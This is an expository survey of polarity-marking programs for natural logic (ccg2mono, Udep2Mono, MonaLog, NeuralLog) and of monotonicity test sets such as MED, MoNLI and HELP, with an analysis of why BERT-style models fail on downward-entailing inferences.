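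The sentence "Every cat that Fido chased ran", which Hu, Icard and Moss (2018), in *Automated Reasoning from Polarized Parse Trees*, work through, needs both rules, because "chased" has no object next to it. The program first works from the words up to the whole sentence, adding marks to the arrows:

1. The lexicon supplies the marks for single words. "Every" has a minus on its noun argument and produces a noun phrase that is upward in its verb phrase. "That", "chased" and "ran" have only pluses.
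2. "Fido" stands for an individual, of type e. Type raising turns it into a function of type (e → t) →⁺ t, which takes a property and returns true if Fido has it.
3. Composition joins this function to "chased". The result, "Fido chased", takes an individual and returns true if Fido chased it. Both functions carry a plus, so the result does too.
4. "That" combines with "Fido chased" and then with "cat" to give "cat that Fido chased". "Every" takes this as its argument.
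5. In CCG the verb is the function and the subject its argument, so "ran" has to accept a whole noun phrase. Hu and Moss added special rules for this. If the noun phrase is upward, like "every cat", the verb keeps its direction. If it is downward, like "no cat", the verb's direction flips. If it is neither, the verb gets no polarity. Here "ran" keeps its direction.

The program then works back from the whole sentence, which is upward, to the words. "Ran" and "every" are upward. The minus on "every" makes "cat that Fido chased" downward, and because this phrase contains only pluses, all four of its words are downward. So the sentence entails "Every black cat that Fido chased moved".

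The researchers corrected by hand the parse used in this derivation. The C&C parser had originally combined "every" with "cat" first and attached "that Fido chased" afterwards. With that grouping, the minus on "every" applies only to "cat", so the polarity of "chased" is not reversed. A program that marked "chased" as upward could then infer "Every cat that Fido chased or barked at ran", which is false if Fido barked at a cat that didn't run.

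Hu and Moss proved that the marks are correct whenever the parse has the right meaning and the lexicon is right. It is not known whether the program finds every polarity it could. One difficulty is that leaving every word unmarked is always permissible, so the algorithm has to look for the most informative marking. The program correctly leaves a word unmarked when other words give it conflicting polarities. In "Every man and no woman sleeps", "every man" makes "sleeps" upward and "no woman" makes it downward.

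Most of the errors that Hu and Moss describe come from the C&C parser. It assigned "most" a different grammatical category from other determiners, so Hu and Moss had to correct those trees by hand, along with the relative clauses. C&C also returns only one parse, so a sentence with two scope readings, such as van Benthem's example about slaying every dragon, is marked with the polarities of only one reading. Other errors come from the lexicon. Chen and Gao report that ccg2mono leaves "attend" upward in "Every member forgot to attend the meeting", and that it gives "dogs" no polarity in "all of the dogs", where it should be downward.

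### Udep2Mono: rules for each grammatical relation

Chen and Gao expected better parses from Universal Dependencies, a scheme that labels the links between words with about 40 relations such as subject, object and determiner. Its parsers have more training data than CCG parsers and cover more languages and kinds of text, including emails and tweets. Chen and Gao's program, Udep2Mono, uses the Stanza parser, also from Stanford.

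In "All dogs eat apples", the parser links "dogs" to "eat" as its subject and "all" to "dogs" as its determiner. These links don't specify which words combine first, so Udep2Mono uses a fixed ranking of the relations to build a binary tree. The subject relation ranks above the determiner relation, so the first split is between "all dogs" and "eat apples".

The program starts at the top of this tree with upward polarity and moves down, applying one rule per relation. The determiner rule looks up "all" and marks "dogs" as downward. For "no", it also reverses the polarity of the rest of the clause. The object rule checks the verb against a dictionary that contains "refuse" and similar verbs. If a noun is downward, the program reverses the polarity of the words in any relative clause that modifies it.

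Chen and Gao adjusted these rules by experiment. An early version of the relative clause rule reversed the polarity of some words twice, so they made every relative clause start as upward, regardless of its context. Unlike Hu and Moss, they give no soundness proof. Their claim that the algorithm "never fails" means only that it returns marks for every parse, including incorrect ones.

None of the three programs handles numbers reliably. If "A dog ate two biscuits" means at least two, we can replace "two" with a smaller number and the sentence will still be true, but if it means exactly two, no other number can replace it. Which meaning is intended often depends on context that isn't in the parse. Udep2Mono assumes "at least", so it makes an error wherever the answer key uses "exactly".

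### The comparison on 56 sentences

Hu and Moss wrote a small set of test sentences, full of quantifiers, conditionals and deliberately difficult numbers, and marked the polarity of each word by hand. Chen and Gao, who count 56 sentences in the set, ran all three programs on it, using the CoreNLP version of NatLog. The "key words" in the table are nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, determiners and numbers, which matter most for inference.

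| Program | Words correct | Key words correct | Sentences with all words correct | Sentences with all key words correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatLog | 69.9% | 68.1% | 28.0% | 28.6% |
| ccg2mono | 76.0% | 78.0% | 44.6% | 50.0% |
| Udep2Mono | 96.5% | 96.5% | 87.5% | 89.2% |

For comparison, Hu and Moss report that marking every word as upward gets 51.0% of the words right but only 5.4% of the sentences.

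Udep2Mono's lead over ccg2mono is too large to be luck with these sentences. It got 49 of them entirely right, while ccg2mono got 25. Chen and Gao also found that Udep2Mono correctly marked every word that ccg2mono did, so it got those same 25 sentences right and 24 more.

Udep2Mono's accuracy on other text is much less certain. The 56 sentences aren't a random sample, because two researchers chose them to cover constructions that interest logicians. Even with a random sample of that size, 49 correct would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 76% to 94%. Chen and Gao also describe no separate set of sentences for developing their rules, so some of the rules may fit these sentences better than new ones.

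The hand-made answer key also differs between the two papers. Both include the sentence "A dog who ate two rotten biscuits was sick for three days". Hu and Moss's paper marks "two", "rotten" and "biscuits" as downward, while Chen and Gao's marks "rotten" and "biscuits" as upward and gives "two" no polarity. Some other differences between the programs are matters of convention, such as whether "the" should behave like "some".

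A word's polarity depends on everything above it in the tree, so one wrong attachment by the parser can reverse the polarity of a whole phrase. In "The market is not impossible to navigate", ccg2mono marks every word as downward, while Udep2Mono marks only "impossible" as downward. Hu and Moss counted 11 test sentences that the CCG parser got wrong and 9 that the dependency parser behind NatLog got wrong.

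Ccg2mono made at least one error in 31 sentences, and bad parses can account for at most 11 of those. Perfect parses would therefore have raised its score from 25 correct sentences to at most 36, still fewer than Udep2Mono's 49. Much of Udep2Mono's improvement must come from its lexicon and rules, although Chen and Gao stress its better parser.

### MonaLog: generating what follows

Once a sentence is marked for polarity, a program can draw inferences from it mostly by substitution. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2019) built MonaLog, an inference engine based on ccg2mono, to find out how far the simplest possible system could get. MonaLog takes a premise, generates sentences that follow from it or contradict it, and checks whether the hypothesis is among them.

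MonaLog takes its replacements from a small knowledge base. Some entries come from WordNet, a database of word meanings that lists hypernyms and hyponyms. MonaLog uses a WordNet entry only if both words occur in the premise or hypothesis, which reduces the risk of confusing a river bank with a financial one. Other entries are general patterns, such as the rule that an adjective plus a noun is more specific than the noun. The order of determiners, from "every" through "most" and "many" to "some", is coded by hand. To produce contradictions, the program swaps "no" and "some" or adds or removes a negation. It makes at most two replacements in a row, and if none of the resulting sentences matches the hypothesis, it outputs "neutral".

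Hu and colleagues tested MonaLog on SICK, a set of about 10,000 human-labelled sentence pairs. It reached 77.2% accuracy, against 86.7% for a fine-tuned BERT. When it answered "entailment" it was right 97.8% of the time, but it found only 46.7% of the pairs labelled as entailments. Most of the pairs it missed involve rewording. Converting passive sentences to active ones beforehand helped a little, but the program still compares strings and has no general way to recognise a paraphrase.

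MonaLog was more useful as a source of training data. Hu and colleagues ran it on the SICK training sentences and got roughly 29,000 new entailments and 13,000 new contradictions. Fine-tuning BERT on the enlarged set raised its accuracy on a partly corrected version of SICK from 85.0% to 86.5%, and to 86.7% when they counted BERT's less confident answers as neutral. They inspected 100 of the generated pairs and judged every label correct, though ten contained unnatural sentences, such as one about a plane "in a very blue sky in a blue sky".

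In one pair they judged correct, a sentence about few large people is inferred from one about few people. This inference is valid only if "few" is downward monotone in its first argument. Udep2Mono's lexicon gives that argument no polarity, so an engine built on it would not have generated the pair.

### NeuralLog: searching for a chain of replacements

Chen, Gao and Moss (2021), in *NeuralLog*, addressed the rewording problem by adding neural models to a logical engine. NeuralLog treats inference as a search for a path from the premise to the hypothesis. Udep2Mono marks the premise, and the program then produces new sentences in three ways:

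- It replaces a word with a hypernym in an upward position or a hyponym in a downward one, using WordNet and a second database, ConceptNet.
- It deletes modifiers in upward positions and inserts them in downward ones. The modifiers it can insert come from the hypothesis.
- It swaps a phrase for a paraphrase. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT that had training in paraphrase detection, scores pairs of phrases, and the program accepts any pair that scores above 0.85.

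The number of possible sentences grows quickly, so NeuralLog keeps only the most promising ones at each step. Another neural model turns each sentence into a vector, and sentences whose vectors are closer to that of the hypothesis rank higher. For example, the program can start from "A motorcyclist with a red helmet is riding a blue motorcycle down the road", delete "with a red helmet", delete "blue", and rephrase the rest to reach "A motorcyclist is riding a motorbike along a roadway". If it finds a path to the hypothesis, it answers "entailment". Otherwise it looks for signs of a contradiction, and if there are none it answers "neutral".

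On SICK, NeuralLog scored 90.3%. Without the paraphrase model it scored 71.4%, and without the monotonicity steps 74.7%, so it needs both.

However, the paraphrase model can introduce unsound replacements. A replacement is safe in every position only if the two phrases mean the same thing, and ALBERT accepts some pairs that don't. For example, Chen and colleagues list the rewording of "fishing poles" as "tools used for fishing" as a success. The second phrase is more general, since a net is also a tool for fishing. The replacement is harmless in their example, which is about two men holding fishing poles. But if no one is holding a fishing pole, it doesn't follow that no one is holding a tool used for fishing. When a chain of replacements includes this step, the soundness of the calculus no longer guarantees the answer.

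Other errors come from the parser or from missing knowledge. In one case, a long list of colours made the parser split a sentence into two trees. In another, the program lacked the information that a man doing a bicycle trick is a cyclist.

### What the score on MED measures

MED is a monotonicity test set that Yanaka and colleagues introduced in 2019. In *Monotonicity Reasoning in the Age of Neural Foundation Models*, Chen and Gao (2023) count 1,820 upward items, 3,270 downward items and 292 that are neither, each labelled entailment or non-entailment. NeuralLog scored 93.4% overall, 91.4% on upward items and 93.9% on downward items. The best BERT model in the same comparison, which had extra training on monotonicity, scored 71.6%.

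NeuralLog has a large advantage here because its programmers gave it the rule that determines the correct answers. MED's strict definition of entailment agrees with the calculus by design, so if a program has the right polarity and the right relation between the two words, it can derive the label. BERT has to learn from examples that direction matters at all. The gap of 22 points therefore shows that a system with the rule built in can apply it to thousands of English sentences, not that NeuralLog is better at learning to reason. That is still a real result, since the program has to parse each sentence and find the relation between the words by itself.

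The test format also helps. Since the program takes its modifiers from the hypothesis, it only has to check a proposed step, not come up with one. When the search fails for any reason, including a bad parse, the answer counts as non-entailment, which is correct for every pair with that label. The published figures imply that NeuralLog correctly answered nearly all of the 292 items that are neither upward nor downward, as we would expect with this default.

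Part of MED may also have a selection effect. Yanaka and colleagues used ccg2mono to find phrases to replace there, so sentences that such a program can't mark at all are probably rare in that part. This matters less for NeuralLog because it uses a different parser and marker.

NeuralLog also scored 3.6 points above BERT on SICK, whose sentence pairs people labelled without aiming at monotonicity. This is some evidence that its advantage isn't limited to tests that follow the calculus. The lead is much smaller than on MED and is probably a better estimate of what the logic adds on general text. Chen and colleagues removed components only in the SICK experiments, so we don't know how much of the MED score depends on the paraphrase model.

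### Uses in testing language models

People who build tests can use polarity marking to find premises that contain a downward position, which are scarce in ordinary text, and to locate the phrase to replace, as ccg2mono did for MED. They can also use it to assign the label, given the direction of the replacement, and to generate pairs for training, as MonaLog did. HELP, a monotonicity dataset from Yanaka and colleagues, was also built for training.

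Errors do more harm in some of these jobs than in others. If a program only proposes premises and people judge the finished pairs, a wrong mark wastes some effort but does not corrupt the test. But if the program also assigns the labels, a wrong mark puts an error in the answer key, and a model that reasons correctly loses a point. Udep2Mono's 3.5% error rate per word would be tolerable for finding premises but a problem for assigning labels, at least without human checks.

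Recent work uses natural logic more than it uses these programs. Abzianidze (2025), in *How often does Natural Logic actually meet Machine Learning?*, surveyed papers from 2023 onwards at the major computational linguistics venues and concluded that natural logic and machine learning meet "fairly often". Most of the systems in the survey check facts by comparing a claim with evidence, assigning one of MacCartney and Manning's relations to each pair of phrases, and joining the relations into a proof. In one of them, QA-NatVer, an instruction-tuned language model helps identify the relations. Abzianidze traces this work back to NatLog and a successor, NaturalLI, and does not name ccg2mono or Udep2Mono.

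Abzianidze presented the survey at a workshop on combining natural logic and machine learning. The five papers in NALOMA's *The 5th Workshop on Natural Logic Meets Machine Learning* (2025) have titles about legal reasoning, images, Japanese comparatives, logic-based inference with language models, and a corpus of mathematics, and none of the titles mentions polarity marking.

One likely reason is that many tests don't need a marker. One study in Abzianidze's survey measures how strongly a context's direction affects a model's answer, using contexts such as "I saw no ___". The writer of that context already knows that the gap is downward. A marker is useful when the sentences come from ordinary text, whose structure nobody planned. The survey ends in the summer of 2025, so it doesn't show whether anyone has used a marker to build a test in 2026.

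## What test sets showed about models trained on general inference data

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers tested BERT and similar models on challenge test sets for monotonicity, which are sets of examples built to test that one skill. The models had learned NLI from other data, either SNLI or MultiNLI. Most did better on upward inferences than on downward ones, and BERT got almost every item wrong on one downward test.

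These results apply to the models of that period. In a pilot study for *LOGicalThought* (2025), newer large language models reached 90 to 95% accuracy on existing NLI benchmarks with basic prompting, but those benchmarks test general inference rather than monotonicity in particular.

### Early evidence from small test sets

Before 2019, few test problems covered monotonicity. Yanaka and colleagues counted 37 single-premise monotonicity problems among the 346 in FraCaS, and 93 monotonicity examples among the 1,650 in the diagnostic set of GLUE, a collection of language tasks for comparing models. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gives the size of its diagnostic set as 1,100. *HELP* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) notes that FraCaS also covers only simple sentence patterns with a very restricted vocabulary.

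Wang and colleagues built the diagnostic set by taking sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers, making small edits, and labelling each resulting pair in both directions. For example, if the timing of a meeting has not been considered, it has not been set, but the reverse doesn't follow. They scored models with a coefficient that is 100 for perfect predictions and 0 for uninformed guessing. The model with the highest overall score got 85 on universal quantifiers such as "all" but −3 on the downward examples. In the predictions of such models, they found that replacing or deleting words affected the answers, but in the wrong direction, as if those words were in an upward context.

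BERT showed the same pattern more strongly. In the HELP experiments, Yanaka and colleagues used a similar scale, on which a negative score means the answers tend to be the opposite of the correct ones. After training on MultiNLI, BERT scored 50.4 on GLUE's 30 upward examples and −67.5 on its 30 downward examples.

With 30 examples per category, a few unusual sentences can change a score a lot. Wang and colleagues also advise against comparing one model's scores on different categories, because the choice of examples in each is somewhat arbitrary. Comparing upward and downward inferences convincingly required a larger test.

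### Building MED

Yanaka and colleagues wanted many natural examples, which meant using online workers, but few such workers know any formal semantics. So they gave the workers small rewriting tasks and left the logic to a program:

1. The researchers parsed sentences from the Parallel Meaning Bank, a collection of sentences with grammatical annotation, and used ccg2mono to mark polarity. They selected 1,485 examples with an upward phrase to rewrite and 1,982 with a downward phrase.
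2. Workers saw each sentence with that phrase underlined and replaced it with more specific phrases in three different ways, for example by adding a modifier or using a hyponym. This produced 15,339 pairs.
3. The calculus supplied the labels. Every replacement was supposed to make a phrase more specific, so pairs with a downward phrase got the label "entailment" and pairs with an upward phrase got "non-entailment".
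4. In a separate task, three workers judged each pair as entailment, non-entailment or unnatural.

One premise in the finished set is "Tom hardly ever listens to music". "Hardly ever" puts "music" in a downward monotone position, so the premise entails "Tom hardly ever listens to rock 'n' roll".

All three workers agreed with the calculus on only 3,354 pairs, or about 22%. On 3,650 pairs, none of them did. The calculus was not necessarily wrong when workers disagreed with it, because "unnatural" also counted as disagreement, and some of the rewritten sentences made no sense, such as "Tom doesn't live in yes". Yanaka and colleagues don't report how many disagreements were of this kind.

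All the workers agreed with the calculus on 28% of the downward pairs but only 15% of the upward ones. To agree with it on an upward pair, they had to reject a hypothesis that adds a detail to the premise. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) found in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* that annotators tend to accept such hypotheses when the added detail is minor, which may explain part of the difference.

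Yanaka and colleagues kept only unanimous pairs as candidates for the test. This makes the answer key more reliable, but we can't use these pairs to compare models with people, because the researchers had already removed the ones that people found difficult.

At this stage every downward pair was an entailment and every upward pair was a non-entailment, so a model could have found the label just by looking for words like "not". To balance the labels, the researchers swapped premise and hypothesis wherever this produced another valid test item, and reversed the label. They didn't swap pairs such as "Tom is no longer a child" and "Tom is no longer a kid", because synonyms entail each other. This gave 4,068 crowdsourced pairs. They added 1,184 examples from 11 linguistics publications, 93 from GLUE and 37 from FraCaS, for a total of 5,382.

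| Context | Entailment | Non-entailment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 628 | 1,192 | 1,820 |
| Downward | 2,072 | 1,198 | 3,270 |
| Non-monotone | 15 | 277 | 292 |
| All | 2,715 | 2,667 | 5,382 |

All 15 non-monotone entailments replace a word with a synonym. The counts in the file the researchers released differ from these published ones, but too little to affect any of the results. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, found 1,818 upward and 3,272 downward pairs in the file.

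### Scores on MED

Yanaka and colleagues tested BERT and four other neural models, including KIM, which has access to a database of word relations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Training data | All | Upward | Downward | Non-monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiMPM | SNLI | 54.6 | 53.5 | 57.6 | 27.4 |
| ESIM | SNLI | 53.8 | 71.1 | 45.2 | 41.8 |
| DeComp | SNLI | 51.4 | 66.1 | 42.1 | 64.4 |
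| KIM | SNLI | 48.0 | 78.8 | 30.3 | 53.1 |
| BERT | SNLI | 45.8 | 50.1 | 46.8 | 7.5 |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 44.7 | 82.7 | 22.8 | 52.7 |

None of the models scored much higher overall than the 50.4% they would get by always answering "entailment", and three scored lower. BERT trained on MultiNLI had the best score on upward inferences but the worst scores on downward inferences and overall.

BERT's total score on MED depends heavily on how many downward pairs the test contains, so the separate scores are more informative. BERT answered about 1,505 of the 1,820 upward pairs correctly, 746 of the 3,270 downward pairs and 154 of the 292 non-monotone pairs, for a total of 2,405 of 5,382, or 44.7%. If MED had contained only upward and downward pairs, in equal numbers, BERT would have scored about 53%.

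A model might fail on these pairs simply because it lacks the information that rock 'n' roll is a kind of music. KIM had better access to such facts than the other models trained on SNLI. It had the best upward score among them but the worst downward score, which suggests that it had information about which word was more general but made the wrong inference from it on downward pairs.

### A consistent error

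BERT's 22.8% on the downward pairs is below what it would have scored by guessing at random or by always giving the same answer. Random guessing would score about 50%, and with 3,270 pairs it would almost never land more than three points away from that. Always answering "entailment" would score 63.4%, and always answering "non-entailment" would score 36.6%.

BERT got 77.2% of the two-way downward questions wrong, so reversing all its answers to them would give a score of 77.2%. To be wrong that often, a model has to respond to something relevant to the correct answer but use it the wrong way round.

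The obvious explanation is that BERT treated every context as upward, answering "entailment" when the hypothesis had the more general of the two phrases and "non-entailment" otherwise. If it did this equally reliably everywhere, its downward score would be 100 − 82.7 = 17.3%, not far from the actual 22.8%. The explanation also fits the non-monotone score of 52.7%. On those pairs, the upward rule is right when the hypothesis is more specific and wrong when it is more general, so we would expect about 50% if both kinds are equally common.

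The explanation doesn't fit every model in the table. BiMPM did slightly better on downward pairs than on upward ones. BERT trained on SNLI scored near 50% on both, and its 7.5% on the 292 non-monotone pairs means it predicted "entailment" for at least 255 of them. That looks more like a general tendency to predict "entailment" than a rule about directions.

An experiment with the word "few" tested more directly whether BERT took account of the operator. Of the 394 problems that all the models got wrong, 148 were downward problems with "few". In one, the premise is "Few of the books had typical or marginal readers" and the hypothesis is that few of the books had some typical readers. The hypothesis follows because "few" is downward in its second argument. It no longer follows if "few" becomes "a few" in both sentences, because "a few" is upward.

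Yanaka and colleagues changed "few" to "a few" in these problems, and in another version they deleted "few" altogether. BERT gave the same answers as before in both cases. It had originally got all of these problems wrong, so they aren't a fair sample of how it handles "few" in general.

### Clues in the hypothesis

Models can often predict the labels in SNLI and MultiNLI from the hypothesis alone. To check whether MED has the same problem, Yanaka and colleagues trained a version of BERT on only the hypotheses from MultiNLI. It scored 24.4% on MED overall and 18.3% on the downward pairs. They concluded that models can't predict MED's labels from the hypotheses alone.

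The clues a model learns from MultiNLI's hypotheses do not help it on MED, where it scored 24.4%, far below chance. Reversing its answers would give 75.6% without any premises, so MED's hypotheses must contain some information about the labels. The clues in them point the opposite way from those in MultiNLI.

Negation could be one such clue. A model that has learned to answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains a word like "not" or "no" would get many MED pairs wrong, because sentences with these words are mostly downward in MED and most downward pairs are entailments. Some of BERT's errors on the full pairs could have come from a rule like this, which doesn't depend on whether a phrase became more general or more specific.

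### Direction or length?

The MED scores are also hard to interpret for a more serious reason. Deleting a modifier usually makes a phrase more general, as when "French dinner" becomes "dinner". A model that appears to treat every context as upward could instead be following a cruder rule, that a sentence entails whatever is left after some of its words are deleted. Wang and colleagues had already linked the errors on GLUE to a shortcut of this kind.

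The two rules differ on pairs with "or", where adding words makes a phrase more general. "Every man sang" entails "Every man sang or danced", and the context is upward, so a model that treats every context as upward should get this right. Yanaka and colleagues report that BERT got only 4.2% of the 96 upward pairs with "or" right, but 80.4% of the 138 downward pairs. In the downward pairs, the shorter sentence usually follows from the longer one. For example, if not many campers have had a sunburn or caught a cold, then not many have caught a cold.

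Both scores are what we would expect from the deletion rule and the reverse of what we would expect from the upward rule. However, BERT may have applied the upward rule but treated "or" as making a phrase more specific, as "and" does. MED can't distinguish these possibilities.

The rest of the downward pairs don't settle the matter either. Most of them, 2,793 of 3,270, don't depend on a relation between two words such as "dog" and "animal", and typically involve adding or removing words instead. BERT scored 18.8% on these and 46.1%, close to chance, on the 477 that do depend on word relations. So the very low downward score comes mostly from pairs where the two rules give the same answer.

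### MoNLI: replacing a single noun

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduced MoNLI, a test set that avoids these problems. It has 2,678 pairs of sentences, and the sentences in each pair differ by a single word.

The researchers built each pair from a random sentence in the SNLI training data. They picked a noun in the sentence, looked up its hypernyms and hyponyms in WordNet, and kept those that fitted the sentence and also occurred in the SNLI training data. Each substitution gave two test items, one for each direction. For instance, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", while the reverse pair is neutral. The noun is in the scope of "not" in 1,202 items, and no downward operator affects it in the other 1,476.

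Geiger and colleagues trained four models on SNLI and tested them on MoNLI. The simplest, CBOW, represents a sentence as an unordered collection of words. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | SNLI test | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 78.9 | 64.6 | 22.9 |
| BiLSTM | 81.6 | 73.2 | 37.9 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 |

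BERT correctly answered about 26 of the 1,202 items with "not", or about 2.2%. That is slightly below the 5.6% we would expect if it had ignored "not" completely and otherwise performed as well as it did on the other sentences. Adding MultiNLI to the training data gave almost the same scores.

This is much better evidence about direction than the MED scores. One noun replaces another, so a rule about deleted words doesn't favour either answer. Both nouns and the original sentence come from SNLI, so unfamiliar vocabulary or grammar can't explain the failure. BERT's 94.4% on sentences without "not" shows that it could usually identify the more general noun.

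BERT's score of 2.2% also cannot be explained by a habit of answering "contradiction" whenever "not" appears. Every substitution appears in both directions, so exactly half of the items are entailments, and a model with that habit would score 50%. To score 2.2%, BERT had to distinguish "plants" from "flowers" and then give the answer that would have been right without the negation.

The other models didn't make this error as consistently. ESIM scored 86.6% without "not" and 39.4% with it. If it had ignored the word, the second score would have been about 13%, so "not" presumably affected some of its answers, though the model was still unreliable.

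MoNLI gains this precision by testing only one downward operator, "not", whereas MED also has "few", "without", "if" and many others. MoNLI's sentences with and without "not" also aren't matched pairs, so other features of the sentences could explain some of the difference between the two scores. This can't matter much for BERT, whose scores differ by 92 points, but it might for the weaker models.

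### The same error in larger models

Two papers from 2021 found the same pattern in RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, after training on MultiNLI. *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) tested the large version of RoBERTa on MED and on part of MoNLI. On MED, it scored 82.1% on upward pairs and 25.8% on downward pairs, close to BERT's results. On MoNLI, it scored 95.2% on pairs without "not" and 5.3% on pairs with it. This model was larger than BERT and scored better on general benchmarks, but it had nearly the same problem.

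The other paper, *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI* (Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021), examined how the errors were distributed. The researchers took sentences with a gap, such as "I did not eat any ___ for breakfast", and filled the gap with many pairs of nouns or noun phrases, such as "fruit" and "raspberries". They then marked which combinations a model got wrong on a grid, with the sentences along one side and the pairs along the other.

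Models trained on MultiNLI tended to get entailments right in upward contexts and wrong in downward contexts, over a wide range of words. Their answers depended on the relation between the two nouns, not on the context. If the models had trouble only with particular words or sentences, the errors would be concentrated in a few rows or columns of the grid. The method produces some strange sentences. For example, not having swum in a person entails not having swum in an Irishman, and a model has probably never seen anything like that in training. But if strangeness were the main cause of the errors, we would expect errors in upward contexts too.

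MoNLI and the grid therefore support the diagnosis that MED alone left uncertain. BERT and RoBERTa had learned a good deal about which words are more general than others, but applied it as if every context were upward. The evidence is strongest for "not" and for single nouns. When words were added or deleted, the length of the hypothesis may also have contributed to the errors.

### What the tests leave open

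The same low test score could have at least three causes. The training data may contain too few downward inferences for any model to learn the rule. The models may be unable to learn it however many examples they see. Or a model may represent the direction of a context in its internal vectors but not use it when choosing an answer. To distinguish these causes, researchers have to train the models on more examples or examine their internal states.

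MED and MoNLI may not be a fair test of these models. Both label pairs by a strict logical standard, while the models learned from labels by annotators who may have used a looser one, like those in Jiang and de Marneffe's study who accepted minor added details.

A looser standard could explain some errors, but not the main one. It makes people accept more hypotheses, including ones that are more specific than the premise. In a downward context, the more specific hypothesis does follow, so a model with a loose standard should do well on such pairs, but BERT rejected almost all of them. About 601 of the MoNLI items with "not" are entailments, like the one from "not holding plants" to "not holding flowers", which seems valid in any ordinary sense of "follows". Since BERT got only about 26 items right in total, it must have rejected at least 575 of these entailments.

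The looser standard is more relevant to the reverse pairs. Someone who hears that three children are not holding flowers may well think they probably aren't holding plants either. BERT's answer of "entailment" is wrong by the strict definition, but some annotators might have given it too.

Some MED items are also open to dispute. One premise is "If it is fine tomorrow, we'll go on a picnic", and the hypothesis adds "in the field" after "tomorrow". Yanaka and colleagues label this as an entailment, although everyday conditionals often allow exceptions. BERT scored 15.8% on the 120 downward items with conditionals. Pairs with "or" can also be odd. "I saw a dog" logically entails "I saw a dog or a small cat with green eyes", but as Yanaka and colleagues point out, people would hardly draw that conclusion unless the context had already mentioned the cat. Annotators who write their own hypotheses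 have little reason to produce such sentences, so a model would rarely see them in training.

Recent evidence suggests that negation and quantifiers didn't confuse the annotators of SNLI and MultiNLI enough to make unreliable labels a major factor in what the models learned. Choi analysed 3,113 pairs from the two collections, each labelled by 100 people, and found that features such as negation, quantifiers and monotonicity explained only a few percent of the variation in how much people disagreed. Those pairs came from a set chosen for low agreement. Choi (2026), in *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, then looked at about 20,000 ordinary pairs with five labels each. Annotators agreed at least as often when the hypothesis contained a downward or non-monotone operator as when it didn't, and the differences were tiny.

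However, annotators can agree with one another and still use a different standard from the calculus. Choi measured how often people gave the same label, not whether the label was logically correct. Also, most hypotheses that contain "not" or "every" don't come from replacing a phrase in the premise. To find out how people label pairs like those in MED and MoNLI, researchers have to test them on such pairs, including the difficult ones.

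## What retraining experiments say about the cause of the failure

Between 2019 and 2021, several groups trained models such as BERT and RoBERTa on extra monotonicity examples and retested them to find out whether the models had failed because they lacked examples of downward inferences or because they could not learn the rule.

The extra training corrected most of the errors on simple sentences, so missing training examples were a large part of the problem. It is harder to tell whether the models learned the actual rule, because cruder rules would also have raised many of the scores.

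### How rare downward inferences are

Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward inferences among the roughly 392,000 pairs in the MultiNLI training set. One goes from "No racin' on the Range" to "No horse racing is allowed on the Range". Negation is more common in MultiNLI, where Geiger and colleagues counted about 18,000 pairs with negation in both sentences, compared with only 38 in SNLI. But such pairs seldom replace a phrase with a more specific one. Yanaka and colleagues looked at 1,700 MultiNLI pairs with "no" or "never" in both sentences and found that most were not downward inferences.

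Getting all 77 examples wrong would lower a model's accuracy on the training data by only 0.02 percentage points, so training gave BERT almost no reason to learn that the direction of inference can reverse.

Yanaka and colleagues suggest that downward inferences are scarce because people find some of them unnatural. Their example, the sentence about "a dog or a small cat with green eyes", is an upward inference, but the explanation also applies to downward inferences, which tend to add details that nobody had a reason to mention. Someone asked for a sentence that follows from "There are no dogs in the park" is unlikely to write "There are no brown poodles in the park".

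### Adding generated examples

To test whether more examples would help, Yanaka and colleagues built HELP, a training set of about 36,000 pairs. A program generated them in four steps:

1. It selected sentences from the Parallel Meaning Bank that contain an operator such as "all", "no", "few" or "if", or the words "and" or "or".
2. It used the grammatical analysis of each sentence to find the operator's arguments and their polarity, taking into account that an outer operator can reverse the polarity again.
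3. It replaced a word with a hypernym or hyponym from WordNet, or deleted a modifier or part of an "and" or "or" phrase. The polarity and the type of change determined the label.
4. It swapped the two sentences to get a second pair.

For instance, "All kids were dancing on the floor" gave "All foster children were dancing on the floor" and "All kids were dancing". Both follow from the original, and both pairs become neutral when the premise and hypothesis are swapped. Yanaka and colleagues judged 146 of 500 sampled pairs unnatural, including one with the sentence "You have no driving happening". They kept such pairs because the data was meant for training, not testing.

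HELP has 21,192 downward pairs and 7,784 upward pairs. The table shows BERT's accuracy on MED with and without HELP in its training data.

| Training data | Upward | Downward | Non-monotone | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 82.7 | 22.8 | 52.7 | 44.7 |
| MultiNLI and HELP | 76.0 | 70.3 | 59.9 | 71.6 |

BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI fell by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Clues in the hypotheses can't explain the improvement on MED, because a version of BERT given only the hypotheses scored 41.1% after the same training. Familiar vocabulary is also an unlikely explanation, since the vocabularies of HELP and MED overlap by only about 15%.

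The kind of training examples mattered more than the number. Yanaka and colleagues also tried adding an older set of about 500,000 generated pairs, which combine several quantifiers but don't replace words with more general or specific ones. On the downward examples in GLUE, where uninformed guessing scores 0, this set raised BERT's score only from −67.5 to −49.3. HELP, less than a tenth the size, raised it to 29.8.

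### What BERT learned from HELP

MED has 240 items in which two reversals cancel. For example, "Every cook who is not a tall man ran" entails "Every cook who is not a man ran". "Tall man" is in the scope of both "not" and "every", so its polarity is upward and the more general "man" can replace it.

Without HELP, BERT got 74.2% of these items right. With HELP, it got 28.7%.

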